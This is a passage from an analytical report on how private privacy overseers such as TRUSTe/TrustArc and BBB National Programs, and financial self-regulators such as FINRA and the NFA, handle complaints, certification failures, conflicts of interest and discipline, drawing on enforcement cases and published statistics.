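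A company that sells software to hospitals may hold far more sensitive data than an online game company. But patients don't have accounts with the software company, and many have never heard of it, so they are unlikely to complain to its accountability agent.

### Agents with no complaints

BBB National Programs became an agent in January 2021 and had received no complaints by its 2024 renewal. Schellman, which APEC recognized in May 2019, had received none when it applied for renewal in September 2024.

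Neither agent has any cases, so neither can publish case notes. Outsiders therefore lose one of the few ways to see how an agent interprets the rules. The Global CBPR Forum requires case notes partly so that agents will apply the rules consistently and people will trust the process.

NCC Group (2023) certifies only companies that comply fully, and says the FTC could bring a claim against it if it let any other company use its seal. This safeguard raises the agent's loss from a false pass in the earlier inequality, but not the chance that somebody discovers one.

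Comparing all eight agents takes some work because APEC files their documents separately and the agents report in different forms. For example, TRUSTe submits annual dispute reports, while Singapore's agency attached its complaint statistics to its 2024 renewal application.

### Complaint bodies under the Data Privacy Framework

The EU-US Data Privacy Framework offers a larger sample. Since July 2023, it has allowed American companies to receive personal data from the European Union if they certify to the US Department of Commerce that they follow a set of privacy principles. Extensions cover data from Britain and Switzerland. Each company must name an independent body to hear complaints free of charge to the complainant.

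Companies can choose among several such bodies, including TrustArc and BBB National Programs. JAMS's *2025 Annual Report on Data Privacy Framework (DPF) Program* (2025) counts 1,246 enrolled organizations, some of them inactive. VeraSafe (2026) had only 37 members in its privacy and verification programs in July 2026.

TrustArc accepts a complaint only if the complainant has already tried to settle the matter with the company. The complaint must concern the complainant's own data or their child's, and must allege that the company broke its published privacy notice. It must also be in English unless the company has arranged for translation, even though the scheme was built for Europeans. BBB National Programs offers translation as needed. The EDPB's *DPF template complaint form* (2026), issued by the board of EU privacy regulators, only advises people to try the company first in most cases,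 and adds that their national regulator can help them do so.

The agents also handle appeals differently. At TrustArc, the compliance director reviews an appeal and the legal department may then review it too, so the whole process stays inside the firm that the company hired. At BBB National Programs, either side can ask an independent panelist to decide. Complainants can still pursue other remedies afterwards, including binding arbitration.

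The latest figures cover the year to mid-July 2026. They come from TrustArc's *2026 Data Privacy Framework Annual Report* (2026) and, for BBB National Programs, from the *Data Privacy Framework Services Procedure Report 2025-2026* (Sridhar, Osei-Tutu and Sullivan, 2026). TrustArc's *Independent Recourse Mechanism Annual Report* (2025) covers the year before and gives two different totals for enrolled companies, 329 and 356.

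| Body and scheme | Period | Companies | Complaints | Complaints per 100 companies | Ended in a change to data or an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe, CBPR and PRP | 2022–23 | 65 | 239 | 368 | 2 |
| TRUSTe, CBPR and PRP | 2023–24 | 58 | 39 | 67 | 1 |
| TrustArc, Data Privacy Framework | 2024–25 | 329 or 356 | 89 | 25 to 27 | 0 |
| TrustArc, Data Privacy Framework | 2025–26 | 330 | 98 | 30 | 1 |
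| BBB National Programs, Data Privacy Framework | 2025–26 | 709 | 107 | 15 | 0 |

TrustArc received 98 complaints in the latest year. Of these, 34 were random typing or otherwise incomprehensible, and only one was eligible. None of the 89 complaints it received the year before was eligible.

BBB National Programs received 107 complaints, but 99 did not identify a company in its program. Seven of the other eight were blank messages, complaints about service, or privacy complaints that the framework didn't cover. The last one looked eligible, but the complainant reported two days later that the issue was resolved, so BBB National Programs investigated no complaints that year. Sridhar and colleagues describe "sustained demand" for the service, which is an overstatement because almost none of the complaints concerned companies in the program.

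TrustArc and BBB National Programs enforce the same principles, but TrustArc received more than 100 times as many complaints per company from people in Europe. Leaving out the incomprehensible ones, it received 64, or about 19 per 100 companies. BBB National Programs, with 709 participants, received one, or 0.14 per 100. Some of TrustArc's complaints were misfiled. The rest of the difference is more likely because its clients have many more individual account holders, as its CBPR clients once did, than because they broke privacy rules 100 times as often.

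In the BBB National Programs scheme, 709 companies produced one potentially eligible complaint in a year. At that rate, an agent with 50 certified companies would receive about one every 14 years. Five years without a complaint is therefore weak evidence either that an agent's companies behave well or that the agent is failing.

### Monitoring bodies under EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also allows for private enforcement bodies. A trade association can write a code of conduct that explains how its industry should apply the law, and under Article 41 the national privacy regulator can accredit a body to monitor the companies that sign up.

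If a company breaks the code, the monitoring body must take appropriate action, which can include suspending or excluding the company. It must tell the regulator what it did and why, so an EU regulator should learn about a suspension even if the company later fixes the problem. A CBPR agent, by contrast, must refer a company only if the breach remains uncorrected and probably also breaks the law.

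Article 41 of the GDPR requires monitoring bodies to make their complaint procedures public. It doesn't require them to publish how many complaints they receive or how many companies they exclude from a code of conduct, so the public may not learn either number.

### How many companies lose their certificates?

TRUSTe's two CBPR reports give no number for certificates suspended or withdrawn because of a breach. They cover complaints, but a suspension can also result from an agent's own monitoring or a failed annual review. The fall from 65 companies to 58 doesn't show how many lost their certificates over a breach, since a company may also leave because it has merged, switched agents or decided that the seal isn't worth the fee.

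Agents have to keep the directory current, but it may not always identify suspensions. When BBB National Programs suspends a company, it updates the entry to show that the company is no longer an active participant, which is probably also what the entry would show after an ordinary departure. Schellman promises to make the suspended status itself public.

The Data Privacy Framework reports come closer to giving a count. TrustArc had no complaints in either year that it needed to escalate because a company failed to resolve them. Its 2025 report lists escalating penalties, from a notice of formal enforcement to termination and, "in extreme cases", publication or referral to the authorities, but doesn't state how often TrustArc used any of them after its own investigations. BBB National Programs has a stricter rule on publicity, which requires its next annual report to name any company it refers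 to a federal agency for defying the complaint procedure. It had no complaints to investigate in 2025–26, so it had no new cases that could lead to a referral.

Clients may prefer less publicity. TrustArc's *Dispute Resolution Services*, a page for prospective customers, says that the program handles 3,000 to 9,000 requests a year and that disputes stay confidential and out of the media and public records. Confidentiality can make a company more willing to settle, but its other customers may never hear about a problem that affects them too.

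### The agents' explanation

The agents can reasonably answer the charge that they never punish anyone by saying that they fix problems before certification. In *A Guide to Global CBPRs* (2025), BBB National Programs promises to work one-on-one with each applicant to find gaps in its practices and help close them. For the Data Privacy Framework, TrustArc similarly assesses a company, gives it a report and action plan, and checks that it has made the required changes. If this works, companies have already fixed whatever a stricter body might have punished them for by the time they are listed in the directory.

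Low complaint numbers are consistent with this explanation, but they would also be low if the reviews were superficial. TRUSTe received hundreds of complaints when its clients served consumers and a few dozen when they mostly didn't, and nothing suggests that its reviews improved enough to explain the sixfold drop. Fixes made before certification also can't prevent breaches that begin after the review, when the agent mostly monitors the privacy notice.

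It would be more useful to know how many applicants needed corrections before certification, and what kind. A thorough review process should find real problems in at least some applicants. TRUSTe's complaint reports don't include this information, but the agents must have it, because both TrustArc and Schellman write each applicant a list of what to fix.

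## What happened when the privacy overseers were themselves checked?

Public authorities have challenged two privacy overseers. The FTC and New York's attorney general each brought a case against TRUSTe. Aristotle, a children's privacy program, gave up its status in 2021 after FTC staff said they would recommend revoking it. As far as its more than 30 published reports show, the panel that vets accountability agents for APEC has never recommended against one.

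### The reviews TRUSTe skipped

TRUSTe began in 1997 as a Californian nonprofit that provided privacy seals for websites. It later added seals for children's sites, mobile apps, cloud services and companies that moved personal data from Europe to the United States. Its published rules required every client to be recertified once a year. At each review, TRUSTe was supposed to check whether the client had new uses for personal data, new owners or a new business model, such as a switch to advertising.

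According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2015), TRUSTe skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. Visitors to a client's website could not have known, since the seal linked to a page on TRUSTe's site that confirmed the seal and gave its validity date.

According to *Seal Program TRUSTe Settles FTC Charges*, a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn, TRUSTe replied that the skipped reviews came to less than 10% of the recertifications it carried out in those years. If so, TRUSTe carried out more than 10,000 reviews, and most clients got the checks that their seals implied.

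The FTC's other charge concerned TRUSTe's description of itself. Until July 2008, TRUSTe required clients to call it "an independent, non-profit organization" in their privacy policies. It then became a for-profit company and told its clients so, but some of their policies still carried the old wording in the fall of 2013.

The commissioners disagreed about this charge. In the FTC's *True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc., Doing Business as TRUSTe, Inc* (2014), three of them argued that TRUSTe could have refused to recertify clients until they corrected the sentence. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented because the sentence was true when TRUSTe supplied it and TRUSTe usually asked clients to update it at recertification.

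Ohlhausen's defense is awkward for TRUSTe because it implies that TRUSTe's reviewers saw a false statement in a privacy policy, asked the client to fix it, and renewed the seal whether or not the client did. TRUSTe didn't insist on the correction, though it was about the easiest one a reviewer could ask for. Perhaps the reviewers thought the error too trivial to hold up a renewal.

The two sides settled in November 2014, and the settlement became final in March 2015. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2015), TRUSTe paid $200,000, less than $200 for each skipped review, and neither admitted nor denied the charges. Until at least 2035, it may not misrepresent how it reviews clients, how often it does so, or its own corporate status. For ten years it had to give the FTC a sworn annual statement about its children's program, covering the number of new seals and how it assessed applicants and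 existing members. It also had to keep detailed records of those assessments. Each later violation of the order could cost it up to $16,000, according to the FTC.

The FTC had charged TRUSTe with deceiving consumers, so its order barred TRUSTe from promising reviews that it didn't carry out. The order didn't require TRUSTe to review every client every year. The children's privacy rule separately requires annual reviews, but for most other seals TRUSTe could have openly promised a review every five years without breaking the order. The FTC also didn't require anyone outside TRUSTe to recheck a sample of its clients.

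### New York looks at the scans

In April 2017 TRUSTe settled with New York's attorney general over its children's privacy program. The case concerned the websites of 32 TRUSTe customers. *Privacy Compliance Company Agrees to a Settlement with the New York Attorney General* (Hunton Privacy Blog, 2017) reports that the attorney general described it as the first enforcement action against a privacy compliance company over children's privacy.

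Since 2013, federal law has in effect stopped children's websites from letting outside companies track their visitors without a parent's consent. TRUSTe used scanning software to look for these trackers. According to *NY AG Settles with TRUSTe Over its COPPA Safe-Harbor Program* (Stein, 2017), the New York attorney general alleged that the scans left out most or all of the children's pages on clients' sites, that TRUSTe didn't give clients the relevant results, and that when a scan did find a tracker, TRUSTe accepted the client's word that it was lawful.

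About six months earlier, the attorney general had accused Hasbro, Viacom, Mattel and JumpStart of letting outside companies track children on their websites. Viacom, Mattel and JumpStart paid $835,000 between them. Hasbro, which belonged to TRUSTe's program, paid no fine, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Settles Probe Over Children's Privacy Certifications*. If membership was the reason, a certification that missed the trackers also spared Hasbro a penalty that its competitors had to pay.

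TRUSTe paid $100,000 and agreed to change how it reviewed clients' sites. Dedicated staff with relevant expertise would scan a substantial portion of each client's site, and TRUSTe would tell the client about every tracker they found. The client would have to explain what each tracker collected and how the tracking company used the information. TRUSTe would decide whether the tracker was lawful instead of relying on the client's assurance, and would keep a database of trackers to help it judge.

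TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, replied that New York's investigation focused on the time before the FTC's order became final in March 2015, and that TRUSTe had already started to improve its certification process by then. His reply answers the suggestion that TRUSTe had gone back to its old ways, but it also means that TRUSTe was probably still doing poor scans while the FTC was investigating it. The FTC brought no charge about those scans. It had asked whether the annual reviews took place, while New York asked what they consisted of. Counting completed reviews would not have shown that the scans missed the children's pages.

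### Aristotle leaves the list

The FTC approved Aristotle's safe harbor program in 2012. Early in 2021, the agency warned Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its member companies closely enough. The FTC found the reply inadequate, and its staff told Aristotle they planned to recommend revoking the approval. Aristotle withdrew on June 1, before the commissioners could vote.

The program was one of seven approved programs and the first to come off the list in the two decades since the children's privacy rule took effect, according to the FTC. Samuel Levine, then acting head of consumer protection at the FTC, saw "a clear conflict of interest" in programs that depend on fees from the companies they police, and promised to scrutinize the others closely. The FTC's announcement doesn't mention a fine. It also doesn't name any member company that broke the rules, so outsiders can't tell how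 serious the lapses were.

MediaPost's *Aristotle Removed From COPPA 'Safe Harbor' Program* quotes Jeff Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy, a privacy group, who said that advocates had complained to the FTC for many years about these programs' failures.

### What the 2025 rule asks of children's programs

The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) requires the programs to disclose much more, mostly to the FTC.

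| Duty | First due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| List all members and every certified website or service, with updates every six months | July 21, 2025 | The public |
| Report each year on members, departures, complaints, assessment results, discipline and the program's business model | October 22, 2025 | The FTC |
| Propose changes to the program's guidelines to match the new rule | October 22, 2025 | The FTC |
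| Report every three years on the technology used to assess members | April 22, 2028 | The FTC |

The yearly report must name the companies that have left the program. The FTC receives these reports from every program, so it can now see whether a company that left one soon joined another, perhaps to find a less strict reviewer. The program must also disclose whether it sells its members other services, such as training.

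A program's annual review of each member must now explicitly cover data security as well as privacy, and two programs objected. kidSAFE argued that reviewing security was beyond the programs' competence and would force them to raise their fees significantly. The Entertainment Software Rating Board, which runs the other program, feared that programs would have to become "data security system auditors". But a third program, CARU, told the FTC that it had been reviewing its members' security for more than 20 years.

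The FTC kept the requirement. It pointed out that the children's privacy rule had always covered security, and that small companies should be cheaper to review than large ones. The objections suggest that programs had meant quite different things by a review, although their members all had the same legal protection.

Other commenters warned that more paperwork would raise fees and drive startups out of the programs. One program, iKeepSafe, welcomed the extra openness because it could help everyone spot common problems.

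The programs write the new reports themselves. The FTC can ask for the underlying assessments, but the rule doesn't require it to recheck a random sample of certified websites, the way the researchers rechecked pollution readings in Gujarat.

The FTC doesn't appear to have acted against any safe harbor program in 2025 or 2026. Its page on the subject, with entries running into 2026, lists 20 cases against companies such as Disney, Amazon and Microsoft, and none against a program. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary from June, the amended rule as a whole became enforceable only on April 22, 2026.

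### Who vets the accountability agents?

Accountability agents answer to the Joint Oversight Panel, a small group of officials from governments in the APEC privacy scheme. The panel checks each agent's application against 15 criteria and writes a recommendation. The agent is then recognized unless an APEC member government objects by a deadline.

In 2024 the panel's three signatories came from the US Department of Commerce, Japan's economy ministry and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The Singaporean authority is an accountability agent, so it helps judge bodies like itself. It doesn't compete with the American agents for clients, but it has an obvious interest in the scheme's reputation. The Department of Commerce also had two roles. It checked that TrustArc's renewal application was complete and forwarded it to the panel, and it also supplied the panel's chair.

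The panel works mainly from documents and from what the agent tells it. Its 2024 report on TrustArc, published by the Global CBPR Forum, describes TrustArc's policies, contracts and procedures and finds that all 15 criteria are met. The report doesn't mention visiting a certified company or trying to repeat one of TrustArc's assessments. The panel states that TrustArc has recertified companies in the APEC scheme every year since 2013, but doesn't explain how it confirmed this. The report also doesn't mention the New York case or the FTC case, although the FTC case was about the same promise to recertify companies every year. The FTC's charges didn't cover TRUSTe's APEC seals, which were new at the time.

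The panel also noted that TrustArc's contracts don't allow it to fine a client, although fines are among the sanctions that APEC lists. TrustArc told the panel that no commercial company would sign a contract that allowed fines, and the panel accepted this as "common understanding for its marketplace". TrustArc is probably right, and its answer shows how client fees limit enforcement, since a company that chooses and pays its overseer can influence what powers the overseer has.

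### The objections from Australia

Volunteers carried out the closest public scrutiny of an accountability agent. TRUSTe applied for APEC recognition in December 2012. According to the FTC's later complaint, it was still skipping reviews at the time. The panel recommended TRUSTe two months later. The Australian government then consulted Nigel Waters, a privacy advocate, who examined the application with colleagues from the Australian Privacy Foundation, a campaign group.

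Waters (2013), in *Application from TRUSTe for recognition as a CBPR Accountability Agent (AA)*, compared TRUSTe's rules for its clients with the APEC requirements they were supposed to match. The rules fell short of at least 21 requirements. They omitted thirteen entirely, including staff training on security, and met the other eight only in part. For example, APEC required companies to collect data fairly, but TRUSTe required only that collection be lawful and not misleading. The panel had discussed none of these gaps.

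Waters also argued that TRUSTe rarely punished anyone. It had about 4,000 members and in a typical year suspended or expelled between five and ten, usually small ones. Facebook held a TRUSTe certificate while committing widely reported privacy breaches, and the FTC, rather than TRUSTe, took action. TRUSTe's application gave no example of a referral to a regulator, and it proposed to refer companies only in extreme cases, after expelling them, which Waters thought was far too late. According to the panel's 2024 account, TrustArc still considers referral only after terminating a client.

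TRUSTe promised to write separate rules for the APEC scheme, and APEC recognized it in June 2013. The new rules required companies to handle complaints in a timely way, train their staff and report data breaches. They also replaced "commercially reasonable" with the stricter "reasonable" throughout. The Australian Privacy Foundation's *Submission opposing the 2014 renewal of recognition of TRUSTe* (2014) credits outside critics with these changes, because neither the panel nor any APEC government had raised the problems. It also lists eight gaps that remained.

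The foundation's international committee, chaired by the researcher Chris Connolly, also checked what the first certified companies told the public. Four of the five companies TRUSTe had certified had privacy policies that limited the certificate to part of their business, even though the APEC rules were meant to cover all the personal data a company held. IBM's certificate, for instance, didn't cover its cloud services and mobile apps. TRUSTe listed more than 60 websites as covered, but many of them didn't mention the scheme, and some of the links were broken. At the time there was no working official directory to check the list against.

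### Conflicts of interest

APEC's rules forbid an agent to certify a related company, or any company whose relationship with it could sway the agent's judgment. If the agent thinks safeguards can deal with a potential conflict, such as a shared director or a commercial relationship, it must tell the panel promptly. The panel can then ask the agent to withdraw.

Connolly's committee argued that TRUSTe was breaking these rules. It reported that the investment firm Accel Partners was the largest owner of TRUSTe and of two of the five certified companies, Yodlee and Lynda.com. One Accel partner sat on the boards of both TRUSTe and Lynda.com. The privacy policies of Yodlee and Lynda.com described TRUSTe as independent and didn't disclose the link.

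Since 2013, TRUSTe has handled conflicts of interest by separating people inside the company. Directors with a conflict step aside, and outside directors don't run daily operations. Clients who buy consulting work with different staff from the ones who certify them. TrustArc also tells the panel when a certified company buys consulting or unrelated technical services. In 2013 the panel kept the details of these arrangements out of its report as confidential business information, which Waters thought unacceptable for a body doing a public job. By 2024 TrustArc was including its conflict policy in its renewal application.

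These safeguards may well stop a consultant from pressuring a colleague who certifies the same client, but they do not address the fee conflict Levine described. Waters also doubted that the panel would have time to study the notices about consulting work. The panel reported in 2024 that it had received "numerous" notices over the years, but gave no example of asking TrustArc to withdraw from an engagement.

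APEC renewed TRUSTe's recognition despite the foundation's objections. The panel's report on the renewal is dated December 29, 2014, six weeks after the FTC announced its settlement. APEC's full published list, which covers all eight agents from 2013 to 2025, contains recognitions, renewals and a few addenda, but no refusal or removal. The panel may have turned some applicants away informally, since those that gave up early might not appear on the list.

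### How long the failures lasted

| Failure | When it began | Who exposed it | When | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe skipped annual reviews | 2006 | FTC | November 2014 | About 8 years |
| TRUSTe's clients wrongly called it a nonprofit | July 2008 | FTC | November 2014 | About 6 years |
| TRUSTe's scans left out children's pages | Before March 2015 | New York's attorney general | April 2017 | At least 2 years |
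| Aristotle monitored its members too little | Between 2012 and 2021 | FTC | August 2021 | Up to 9 years |
| TRUSTe's rules fell short of APEC's | December 2012 | Waters and colleagues | March 2013 | 3 months |
| TRUSTe certified companies that shared its main investor | 2013 or 2014 | Australian Privacy Foundation | June 2014 | Less than a year |

The delays are measured up to the date when the public found out. The authorities must have known earlier, since an investigation takes time, and TRUSTe had stopped skipping reviews almost two years before the FTC announced the case.

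The Australians worked much faster, but they could find only what was in documents or on websites. Waters criticized TRUSTe's recertification process in March 2013 without knowing that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 reviews over the previous seven years. Finding that out required access to TRUSTe's own records. Unlike Waters, the Joint Oversight Panel had the confidential parts of the application and could ask for more, yet it raised none of the six problems first.

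## How does FINRA enforce rules on brokers, and with what results?

FINRA punishes firms and people far more often than the privacy overseers do. In 2025 it barred 187 people from the brokerage business, suspended another 235 and expelled one firm. But by one law firm's count, its disciplinary cases have fallen by about two-thirds since 2015. Researchers have also found that many brokers with records of misconduct keep selling investments.

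### How FINRA watches brokers

Because membership is compulsory, FINRA covers the whole industry. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) reports about 3,200 member firms with 630,000 registered people. FINRA had about 3,700 employees at the end of 2025, more than one per firm.

The SEC registers brokers and sets broad policy, while FINRA does the daily checking. FINRA invites comments on a new rule from its members, investors and others before the SEC approves it, and the process can take years. In 2018 and 2019, for example, FINRA proposed two rules on brokers with bad records, and it adopted them in 2021.

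In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations of firms, chosen according to risk, which is enough to cover at most 30% of its members. But FINRA typically examines more than half of its firms in a year, according to *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025). The difference probably comes from examinations that follow up a specific concern. FINRA counted more than 6,500 of these and other investigations in 2025. It usually holds firms responsible for what their brokers do, and disciplines firms that fail to supervise them.

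FINRA also monitors trading for manipulation and other misconduct, and its systems processed an average of 884.9 billion market events a day in 2025. It does this work for the organizations that run 35 stock and options exchanges, so it can trace a scheme whose trades are spread across several exchanges. FINRA can look for such schemes without waiting for complaints from customers, who couldn't spot them from their account statements.

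The public can look up any broker on BrokerCheck, a free FINRA website that lists each broker's past jobs, customer complaints, arbitration results, and regulatory or criminal penalties. The directory of companies with privacy certificates gives no such history.

### The path of a case

FINRA closes many investigations with informal action or none. In 2025 it expanded a program that lets firms fix potentially widespread problems before a formal review. A firm or broker facing formal charges can settle by signing a letter that accepts FINRA's findings and penalty and gives up the right to a hearing.

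If a firm or broker contests the charges, a hearing panel decides the case. People from member firms can sit as judges in some cases. The losing side can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA body with members from inside and outside the industry, and FINRA's board can review the council's decision. After that, the firm or broker can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court.

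Alpine Securities, a firm in Salt Lake City, has been through most of these steps. According to FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions June 2025* (2025), the council upheld part of the hearing officers' decision and changed the rest. It expelled Alpine for charging customers an unfair account fee of $5,000 a month, making unauthorized transactions and misusing customers' assets, and ordered the firm to repay them $802,678.77. It also found that Alpine's unfair prices on hundreds of trades were enough on their own to justify expulsion. Alpine appealed to the SEC in April 2025, and has separately challenged FINRA's powers on constitutional grounds.

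Customers who think FINRA was too lenient with a broker can't use these appeals, because they aren't parties to the case. They can seek compensation through arbitration, which FINRA also runs, at a much lower cost than going to court. FINRA's *Dispute Resolution Services Statistics* show 2,597 new arbitration cases in 2025, though these include disputes between firms and their staff.

### Who pays, and how much

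FINRA and its subsidiaries had operating revenue of $1.66 billion in 2025. Regulatory fees on members supplied 60%, and charges for particular services, such as registering brokers, running qualification exams and reviewing advertisements, supplied 23%. The remaining 17% came from contract work, mainly monitoring for exchanges and running the central record of American stock and options trading.

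These sums are small next to the industry's income. Brokerage firms took in $776.8 billion in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*. The regulatory fees, after rebates, were about 0.13% of that.

FINRA's fees rise with firms' revenue and trading, so it collects more than it planned during a boom. Its 2025 accounts include $150 million in rebates to members, almost twice the $77.6 million it imposed in fines and confiscated profits. FINRA had some reason to give money back, since it is a nonprofit that aims to break even and its reserves had reached $2.3 billion.

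FINRA's workforce also shrank during 2025, from about 4,200 to about 3,700, partly through voluntary buyouts. Its *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) lists planned operating expenses of $1.22 billion, about 10% less than the 2025 budget. FINRA attributes the cut to a reorganization intended to improve efficiency. That may be right, but the SEC warned in 2004 that efficiency can be hard to tell from underfunding, and the warning applies to FINRA because it is cutting staff while sending rebates to its members.

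### How often FINRA punishes

Investors sent FINRA about 15,000 complaints in 2025, or roughly 470 for every 100 firms, which isn't very far above TRUSTe's rate in 2022–23. Complaints to TRUSTe rarely changed anything, while FINRA punishes hundreds of people a year. However, many of FINRA's cases start from examinations or surveillance rather than complaints.

The table below combines the 2025 report with FINRA's *Key Statistics* for 2020 to 2024 and an infographic from FINRA for 2016.

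| | 2016 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor complaints | – | 5,472 | 11,180 | 11,908 | about 15,000 |
| Fines and confiscated profits | $176m | $60.7m | $64.4m | $75.6m | $77.6m |
| Restitution to customers | $27.9m | $25.2m | $26.2m | $24.0m | $17.1m |
| People barred | 517 | 246 | 227 | 182 | 187 |
| People suspended | 727 | 375 | 328 | 354 | 235 |
| Firms expelled | 31 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
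| Cases referred to government or other regulators | – | 1,781 | 1,615 | 1,369 | 1,729 |

The columns aren't perfectly comparable. The figures for 2020 to 2024 include cases that FINRA resolved on behalf of exchanges, and its annual report gives a lower total for fines in 2024, about $66 million. FINRA also describes the complaints slightly differently in 2025. Still, a fall from 31 expulsions to one, or from 517 bars to 187, is too large for differences in definition to explain.

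Referrals haven't fallen in the same way. They cover suspected fraud, insider trading and other misconduct. Many probably concern traders whom FINRA can observe but can't discipline because they aren't brokers.

The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counts FINRA's disciplinary cases each year from FINRA's monthly reports, news releases and databases. Its count rose from 903 in 2008 to 1,344 in 2015, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra restitutions more than doubled in 2017, disciplinary actions study finds*. By 2025 it had dropped to 431, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). FINRA's own totals are higher (730 in 2024, compared with Eversheds' 552), partly because they include minor violations and the exchange cases.

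FINRA also has fewer members than it used to, but that explains only a little of the decline.

| | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Member firms | about 3,900 | about 3,200 |
| Disciplinary cases (Eversheds count) | 1,201 | 431 |
| Cases per 100 firms | 31 | 13 |

Fines have moved less steadily, because a few large cases can change a year's total. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that fines in the Eversheds count rose from $59 million in 2024 to $75 million in 2025. The 2025 total includes a $26 million penalty against two Robinhood companies. Without it, fines would have fallen by 15%, according to Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*. Restitution varies even more. It reached $96.2 million in 2015, according to InvestmentNews's *Finra restitution to investors triples to $96.2 million in 2015* (2016). That was more than five times the 2025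 figure.

There are several possible reasons for the drop in cases. FINRA says its counts leave out the many investigations it resolves informally, and it has been promoting informal fixes. Brokers may be behaving better, although complaints have risen since 2020. That rise could reflect growth in business, since the industry's revenue nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025. FINRA may also have become more lenient. None of these counts includes misconduct that FINRA never noticed, such as Bernard Madoff's fraud, which it missed for years.

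Executives of small firms have long complained that FINRA goes after them because they can't afford to fight back. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) cites lawyers who say small firms still get plenty of FINRA's attention even as it brings fewer actions against firms.

### What fines may pay for

An overseer that could spend its fines freely would have a reason to fine too much. FINRA's budget therefore assumes that it will collect no fines at all, and fines don't affect its employees' pay. Its board or finance committee must approve any use of the money, for one of four purposes:

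- one-time projects that improve FINRA's oversight or help firms comply
- education for investors, firms and FINRA's own staff
- projects that new legal, regulatory or audit requirements make necessary
- rebuilding reserves that have fallen too low

FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists $84.9 million of spending that met these conditions. FINRA spent $62.3 million of this on computer systems and similar projects, including tools for examiners and market surveillance. It spent another $9.0 million on helping firms comply, $8.8 million on staff training and $4.8 million on investor education. Fines covered $74.2 million of the total, and reserves and surplus income covered the other $10.7 million. Separately, FINRA gave $3.4 million in confiscated profits to its educational foundation.

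This arrangement doesn't fully remove the incentive to collect more fines. Eligible projects cost more than the fines brought in, so each extra dollar of fines would have saved FINRA a dollar of its other money. But FINRA had $2.3 billion in reserves, so it had little need for the savings. Some of the fine money also pays for compliance courses and tools for the industry. Harmed customers get none of it because firms pay them restitution separately.

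In 2018, FINRA published its first report on how it spent the money it collected from fines, after routine criticism that it didn't tell members where the money went, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra gives first report on where it spent money collected from fines* (2018).

### A smaller SRO for futures

The National Futures Association (NFA) does a similar job for firms that deal in futures and other derivatives. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which supervises the NFA, requires registered firms to join and has the NFA register them. The NFA gets most of its income from members' dues and a charge on futures trades.

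NFA's *2025 Annual Review* (2025) counts 2,831 members, 37,057 associates and 512 employees at the end of June 2025. The NFA has about one employee for every six members, far fewer per member than FINRA. But its members are much smaller, averaging 13 associates each, while FINRA firms average almost 200 registered people. Per person overseen, the NFA has more than twice as many employees as FINRA.

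The NFA returned about $640,000 to more than 260 people in its 2025 financial year, an average of less than $2,500 each. Its board has eight public representatives and 14 directors from the industry, including executives of Goldman Sachs and the exchange operator CME Group. The commission directly reviews or approves the NFA's most significant actions.

### Brokers who offend again

Outsiders can use BrokerCheck to test whether discipline and publicity keep dishonest brokers out of the business. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) draws on BrokerCheck records of 1.2 million people who were registered in the United States at some point between 2005 and 2015. About half had left the industry by the end of that period.

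"The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct" found that 7.28% of advisers had a record of misconduct, which could be a regulatory penalty, a criminal conviction, a dismissal after allegations, or a customer complaint that ended in a settlement or award. A settlement doesn't prove wrongdoing, because firms sometimes pay to end a weak complaint. But the median settlement was $40,000, which is a lot to pay for that reason alone. The records also miss any misconduct that nobody reported.

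About a third of the advisers with a record of misconduct had offended more than once. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, even compared with colleagues at the same firm at the same time. Complaints fall on the same people too often for most of them to be bad luck.

About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. Their pay fell by about 10%, and they tended to move to firms that already employed more people with misconduct records. These firms were also less likely to fire anyone for new misconduct.

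More than one in seven advisers at Oppenheimer had a record of misconduct, compared with fewer than one in a hundred at Goldman Sachs. Misconduct was more common at firms serving ordinary investors and in counties with older and less educated populations. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialize in misconduct and sell to customers who don't know that the records exist or can't interpret them.

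The study can't measure how much misconduct FINRA prevents, because it has no comparison group of brokers outside FINRA's oversight. It does show that many of the brokers most likely to reoffend stayed in the industry despite penalties and public records, even though FINRA already had the information to identify them. Earlier research found that the 20% of brokers predicted to be riskiest accounted for more than 55% of the cases in which customers were harmed.

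### Complaints that disappear

Brokers can ask arbitrators to delete a customer's complaint from BrokerCheck, a process called expungement. It exists because FINRA posts complaints with little checking, and some are false. *Deleting misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) found 6,660 requests between 2007 and 2016, covering about 12% of the allegations made by customers and firms. When arbitrators ruled on the merits, they granted 84% of the requests.

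Brokers who got complaints deleted were later 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to face new misconduct allegations. If the deleted complaints had been baseless, these brokers should have faced new allegations at about the same rate as others. Egan and colleagues found a higher, fivefold risk for brokers with a visible record, so the arbitrators may have removed some of the weaker complaints. The comparison is loose because the two studies define misconduct differently.

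Honigsberg and Jacob also tested whether expungement itself leads to more misconduct. FINRA's software draws a random list of possible arbitrators for each case, and the two sides then strike out names and rank the rest. Some brokers get a lenient list by chance, so comparing them with brokers who got a stricter list shows what happens when similar brokers are granted or denied expungement.

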